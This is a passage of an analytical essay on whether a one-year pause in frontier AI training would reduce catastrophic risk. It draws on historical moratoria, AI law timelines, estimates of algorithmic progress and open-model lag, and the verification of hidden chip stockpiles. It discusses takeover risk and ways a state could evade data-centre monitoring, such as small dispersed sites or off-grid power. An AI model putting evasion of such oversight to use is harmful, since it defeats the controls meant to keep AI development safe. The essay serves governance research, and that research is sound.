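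The advisory board spent about seven months deciding how to assess the risks, according to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016). A contractor then produced a risk-benefit assessment about 1,000 pages long. The board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began.

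The new policy required a department-level review before the government could fund research expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, an office of the US health department, lists only four projects. Reviewers approved two with changes and judged the dangerous parts of the other two unacceptable for funding. The pause had halted both approved projects.

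Experts were lukewarm about the new policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who wanted much tighter control, called it "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see whether the new system worked before the government lifted the pause. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later recommended that the health department define "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that determines which projects need review. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause.

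The United States is going through much the same process again. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline, and a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The government released the policy on 28 July 2026, 449 days after the order. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the affected research would still stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements, which could take another 120 days under the government's timeline.

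### What twelve months would have bought

The table shows what each group would have had if its moratorium had ended after exactly one year.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Until a conference | One year | Less than a year |
| Actual length | 7 months | 34 months | 38 months |
| Progress after 12 months | Recommendations from the conference | Unfinished talks and a new satellite programme | A method for assessing the risks |
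| Time until final rules | About 23 months | 57 months, for a partial ban | 38 months |

These are only three cases, and people remember them partly because they were unusual, so they give a rough idea of the pace rather than an average. They suggest that a year is enough for an expert assessment or a set of recommendations, but turning those into enforceable rules usually takes longer.

The two moratoria on biological research each had a defined task and a condition for restarting, and both ended with rules. Any of the three governments could end the nuclear moratorium whenever it chose, and it ended with a broken promise. Carlsmith's argument that any restraint on AI should include a route to approval fits this pattern. But the gain-of-function pause was slow even though it had a condition for restarting. Asilomar probably moved faster partly because the scientists who wrote its recommendations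 wanted to resume their own experiments, whereas officials lost little if the gain-of-function policy arrived a year late.

Enforcement mattered more than having few participants. Only three governments took part in the nuclear moratorium, while the recombinant DNA letter applied to researchers around the world, but one funder could enforce the DNA guidelines on most of those researchers. A government could similarly enforce rules on AI companies in its own country, but nobody could enforce them on the United States and China. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint.

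The Soviet preparations are the most worrying precedent for an AI pause. Companies could keep collecting data, designing models and building data centres without training anything. A company that did this for a year would restart with a large advantage over one that moved its staff to safety work. Hidden projects would make the problem worse.

However, the incentives may be better than they were in 1961. The Soviet Union could resume testing without much fear that its own tests would destroy it. Carlsmith compares AI development to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. A country that races ahead may be destroyed by its own AI, so it can have a reason to hold back even without a treaty. This works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that doesn't would see a one-year pause much as the Soviet military saw the test moratorium.

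### How fast AI rules are arriving

AI law has moved at a similar pace. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, less than a week before, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties will therefore start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

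American states have moved faster, mainly because their laws require less. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Even so, New York's law will not take effect until January 2027.

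Amodei now wants Congress to go further by requiring outside testing and letting the government block dangerous models. He notes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that early government actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI. A one-year pause would close a one-year gap if lawmakers kept working at the same speed, but the gap would start to grow again when training resumed.

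Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. These are useful beginnings, but neither limits what the two countries can train. Formal talks on banning nuclear tests took nearly five years to produce a partial ban, even though experts had agreed on most of the detection methods before the talks began.

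Verification tools have the least evidence behind them. Alexander estimates that the technology to monitor other countries' data centres would take one to two years. This is the clearest published figure, but it is a forecast by people who support the plan. The detection satellites took four years, and the two gain-of-function policies each took more than three times as long as planned. If the monitoring technology also took three times as long as forecast, it would take three to six years.

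An AI pause might do better, partly because inspectors would be looking for large numbers of specialised chips from a small set of suppliers. Carlsmith thinks this gives governments a lot of leverage. He also points out that countries can achieve far more than usual when they feel threatened, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

### Slipping deadlines and moving targets

A critic could say that governance work expands to fill the time available. The gain-of-function timetable allowed nine months, but the work took 38. Negotiators at Geneva held 353 sessions in about three years without agreeing on a ban. If a pause takes away the pressure to finish, an extra year might produce only a few months of extra progress. The 2025 order shows that even a short official deadline may not help.

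One argument for a pause is that AI laws take a long time to write partly because the technology keeps changing. The EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic feared that early laws would impose pointless requirements while missing the most important risks. He says he has seen the same problem in the company's voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements can lead staff to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. During a pause, lawmakers could write rules for models they can examine, and those models would still be the strongest when the rules were finished.

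I find this reply persuasive about drafting but less so about the rules themselves, because the dangerous models will arrive after the pause. A rule that fits the models of 2027 may fit those of 2029 poorly. The recombinant DNA guidelines included a procedure for amending them as researchers learned more. An AI law could do the same, although Amodei points out that laws are much harder to change than voluntary policies.

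How the pause ends matters at least as much. The gain-of-function pause lasted until the policy was ready, so the delays held up research but did not let anyone restart without rules. A fixed one-year pause would have ended 26 months before the policy existed. A pause that continues until the rules are finished avoids this, but it might last for many years, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for weak rules to end it sooner.

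### Percentage points of risk

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many percentage points of catastrophic risk a year of governance work would remove. Lifland's estimates come closest. He puts the chance of an AI takeover 5 points lower with domestic regulation, but that difference includes the benefit of about five extra months. None of the historical moratoria has a measured reduction in risk that could be used instead.

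A rough calculation can at least show what the estimate would depend on. Suppose the baseline risk is 20%, and good rules would remove a quarter of it, or 5 percentage points, if they were in force before dangerous systems arrived. Suppose also that the rules are equally likely to be ready at any time between two and six years from now. These numbers are invented. The table shows the effect of delaying the dangerous systems by one year.

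| When dangerous systems would arrive without a pause | Chance rules are ready, no pause | Chance rules are ready, with pause | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year from now | 0% | 0% | None |
| 3 years from now | 25% | 50% | 1.25 points |
| 3 years from now, but the pause makes the rules 6 months late | 25% | 37.5% | 0.6 points |
| 6 years from now | 100% | 100% | None |

A one-year pause helps governance only if the rules would be ready in time with it but not without it. If dangerous systems are very close, a year is too short for lawmakers to finish the rules, though it might be enough if they started before the pause. If dangerous systems are far away, the rules will be ready anyway. In between, the gain is about as large as the 1 point at the top of Carlsmith's break-even range, and it adds to whatever the year does for alignment.

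## How much progress continues outside a pause

A twelve-month pause will probably delay dangerous systems by less than twelve months. Researchers may keep finding better algorithms during the year, developers who haven't joined the pause will keep training models, and some who have joined may cheat. The net delay depends on how much progress continues in these ways.

### Better algorithms

Developers make AI more capable by training with more computing power and by finding algorithms that need less of it. Suppose that the computing power used in the largest training runs normally grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. The two effects multiply, so an ordinary year is equivalent to a 13.5-fold increase in computing power. If a pause freezes computing power but lets research on algorithms continue as usual,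 developers still get the threefold gain from better algorithms.

Each multiplication of computing power tends to bring a similar step in capability, so the comparison needs a logarithmic scale:

share of progress that continues = ln 3 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 0.42

By the end of the year, developers would have made five months of ordinary progress, so the pause would have delayed them by about seven months, or 0.58 years.

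Even that requires companies to stop adding chips. If they keep building data centres during the year and only postpone large training runs, they will restart with nearly all the chips and algorithms they would have had anyway. A dangerous system due three years from now would then arrive almost on schedule. The pause would still delay a system due during the year itself.

The 4.5 figure is rough, but it doesn't need to be exact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1-fold a year for notable models, which would shorten the net delay by less than a week. The pace of algorithmic progress matters more, and estimates of it vary. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (range 5 to 14). Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a slower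 rate for 2012 to 2023.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Progress that continues | Net delay from a 12-month freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 28% | 8.6 months |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 33% | 8.0 months |
| 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 41% | 7.1 months |
| 3-fold | Common round figure | 42% | 6.9 months |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 53% | 5.7 months |
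| 6-fold | Hypothetical faster rate | 54% | 5.5 months |

The bottom row matters in practice. If AI systems made research on algorithms 1.6 times as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become sixfold. Doubling the speed would make it ninefold and cut the net delay to about five months. This is a problem for people who want to pause late, when AI can do research, because a late pause would allow more algorithmic progress than an early one unless it also stopped companies from using their AI systems for capability research.

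### Would algorithms improve without large experiments?

All of these figures hold only if a freeze on computing power does not slow algorithmic progress. Carlsmith expects that it would, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments and fewer people would be working on capabilities. If algorithmic progress slowed to half its usual pace, the net delay in the threefold case would rise from seven months to nine and a half.

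Gundlach and colleagues have the best evidence for a large slowdown. They trained small language models built as Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and others built as LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformers' advantage therefore grew with scale, and extrapolating the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

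In this reconstruction, 88% of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 (measured in logarithms) came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Improvements that help equally at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in those eleven years, or about 9% a year. If only these improvements continued during a one-year pause, the pause would delay progress by about eleven and a half months.

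That is probably too hopeful. Developers could apply a new design found during the pause at today's scale, without waiting for computing power to grow. By the same extrapolation, the Transformer already had a 77-fold advantage at the computing levels of 2017, the year it was introduced. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out gains from reinforcement learning and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training, though such models are more expensive to run. At 13.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain is more than ten months of ordinary progress, so one such discovery could offset most of a one-year pause.

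Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a different person from Matthew Barnett, who doubts the value of a pause) provides opposing evidence. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented open models, and estimates how much computing power researchers used to develop each one. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

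His count gives every innovation equal weight and includes only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. It also omits innovations that closed companies kept secret. But a pause that froze computing power at its 2026 level would leave researchers with far more than eight chips.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an idea can take little computing power to find but a lot to produce large gains. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips, and that design accounts for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. During a pause, researchers could keep finding such ideas and apply them in the first large training run afterwards. The main obstacle would be recognising them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm with large benefits at scale may look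 unimpressive in a small experiment, and a pause would forbid the large run that could show whether it works.

Other work doesn't settle how much progress would continue. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that innovations not needing large amounts of computing power gave up to a 3.5-fold gain, but that the most important advances did need it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains by assuming they are the same at every scale, and leaves testing this to later work. Seven months of lost progress is a reasonable central estimate for a one-year global freeze on computing power, with perhaps five months if AI speeds up research and nine or ten if the freeze badly slows it.

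Regulators could recover some of the lost time by tightening the limits as algorithms improve, and Carlsmith suggests building such adjustments into an agreement. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, cutting the largest permitted training run to a third of its size would keep capability about constant. This would work for ordinary improvements, but regulators could hardly anticipate a tenfold jump in efficiency.

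### Developers who don't take part

If any developer stays outside the pause, the pausing developers' lead matters. The available measurements mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. On the same index, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, in November 2025, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

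Other measurements give a wider range. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a different index. The gap is larger for cyberattacks, one of the more dangerous abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's four-month estimate to nearly eight months. The correction may be too large, because private testers often use open models through outside providers, some of which serve degraded versions.

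None of this measures the lead in unreleased models. Release dates understate the lead of a company that uses its models internally for months before releasing them, and of a country with many such companies.

A country's lead over its rivals limits how much time it can gain by pausing alone. Suppose the leading country would build a dangerous system in January 2029 and its rival four months later. If the leader pauses for a year and the rival continues at its usual speed, the leader's system moves to January 2030, but the rival's still arrives in May 2029. The first dangerous system anywhere is delayed by four months, and the other eight months of the pause only put the leader further behind.

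The rival may slow down, though, because its developers would have less to copy or steal. If half of the rival's speed depends on the leader's work, a pause in the leading country halves that speed, and the rival needs eight months to close a four-month gap. If two thirds depends on it, the rival needs all twelve months of the pause. Nobody has measured this fraction, and the rival would probably slow further once it reached the frontier and had nobody to copy.

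The effect also depends on what the leader publishes during the pause. Safety research can reveal how a company builds its models, so publishing more of it would help a rival catch up sooner. Keeping the research secret would protect the lead but deprive the rival of safety knowledge it would need if it built the dangerous system first.

### Hidden projects

Even if every important country joined, one of them might continue in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. Epoch had found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

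Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less confident about large sites. It puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate that much, so a government might be able to power a hidden site without the public grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A violator could instead spread its training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this a growing problem for inspections, but not for whistleblowers or for records that follow each chip from the factory.

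New chips are much easier to control than old ones. A single company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the specialised memory, and one makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a tracking system based on these companies to work. If it does, inspectors would be left to find chips hidden before the agreement began.

Some forecasts assume more hidden chips than a single site could hold. *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the *AI 2040* proposal, mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find it. One branch of the *AI 2040* scenario assumes 500,000 at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million.

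How far a hidden project can get depends on how much computing power it has relative to what the leading developer had when the pause began. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, a project with 10% as much would match the frozen frontier in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. The table extends his calculation to other percentages and rates of improvement.

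| Hidden computing power, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.25% | 3.6 years | 5.8 years | 10.1 years |

At the central rate, a hidden project would need about 35% of the leader's computing power just to match the strongest existing models within a one-year pause. A small team with few chips for experiments would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry did, unless it could copy someone else's. Hidden projects are therefore a much weaker objection to a one-year pause than to a ten-year one. The exception would be a government that secretly kept using a large part of a leading company's computing power.

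Published estimates give little information on how quickly inspectors would find a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible in less than a year. That would be fast enough for a long agreement, but in a one-year pause it might catch a violator only near the end. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme across many facilities for many years, violating a treaty that had no effective means of verification.

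Research on algorithms is harder still to police, because it doesn't need a large building. Carlsmith thinks each country may continue it secretly because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to stop. International approval of new models could make this worse. Inspectors might need to see how a developer built a model to judge whether it is safe, and the leading country would assume that a rival's inspectors were passing the details home. Any hidden project there would then get the leader's best algorithms. Still, he guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world.

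### When a pause increases the risk

A pause may raise the risk if progress continues elsewhere and a less careful developer takes the lead. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country wins the race, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

The rival may hold back too, because rushing alone would raise its own chance of extinction from 10% to something like 50%, which is the reasoning behind Carlsmith's stag-hunt comparison. Racing looks even worse if the two countries' safety efforts might fail independently, since a second attempt to build superintelligence would then add a separate chance of disaster.

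The example also shows how confident you need to be in the rival. If you could be sure of winning a race, holding back lowers the risk as long as the rival has more than a 20% chance of holding back as well:

10% × q + 60% × (1 − q) < 50%, which gives q > 20%

where q is the chance that the rival holds back. But the 10% describes a long period of joint restraint. Suppose that a single year of joint pause lowered the risk only from 50% to 40%. The rival would then need a better than even chance of joining.

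People who care which country leads afterwards will want a higher chance that the rival holds back before they do so themselves. For example, someone might consider a future led by the rival half as good as one led by their own country, and a future after joint restraint halfway between the two. With the original risks, that person should hold back only if the rival has more than about a 63% chance of doing so. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously and criticises some safety advocates for dismissing it. A country could lose its lead through rules that only democracies adopt, or through too much sharing under an international deal.

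If the rival's government doesn't believe AI could cause extinction, an agreement has to rest on enforcement or on dangers the government does believe in, such as bioterrorism or another country's sudden military superiority.

### A worked case

Greenblatt guesses that a year of well-used delay would halve a 40% risk, a gross reduction of 20 percentage points. If shorter delays reduce risk at the same exponential rate, the remaining risk is 40% × 0.5^t, where t is the net delay in years. If a rival's system is 1.2 times as risky as the leader's, the ratio in Carlsmith's example, its risk is 48% without extra safety work.

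If every country joins and computing power stops growing while algorithms improve threefold, the net delay is seven months. The risk falls to about 27%, so the pause removes 13 percentage points instead of 20.

In a one-country pause with the same rules, the leader also loses seven months of progress. With an eight-month lead, it still builds the first dangerous system, and the pause again removes 13 points. With a four-month lead, the rival builds it first, and the result depends on whether the rival uses the safety knowledge gained in the meantime.

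| Twelve-month pause | Net delay of the first dangerous system | Who builds it | Risk left | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, no leakage | 12 months | Leader | 20% | −20 points |
| Global, algorithms keep improving | 7 months | Leader | 27% | −13 points |
| One country, eight-month lead | 7 months | Leader | 27% | −13 points |
| One country, four-month lead, rival uses all the new safety work | 4 months | Rival | 38% | −2 points |
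| One country, four-month lead, rival uses none of it | 4 months | Rival | 48% | +8 points |

If the leader is four months ahead, the pause helps only if the rival absorbs more than three of the four months' worth of safety work. The leader could avoid this problem by restarting after about seven months, because continued research on algorithms would have limited its loss to four months by then. That shorter pause would remove about 8 points of risk, but only if the government knew how long the lead was and ended the pause on time. Published measurements of the lead range from under four months to nearly eight, so they don't settle whether a full year would be safe.

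If a year of delay removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the global pause removes about 2 points. The last row stays at +8, because the harm from handing over the lead doesn't depend on how fast safety research goes.
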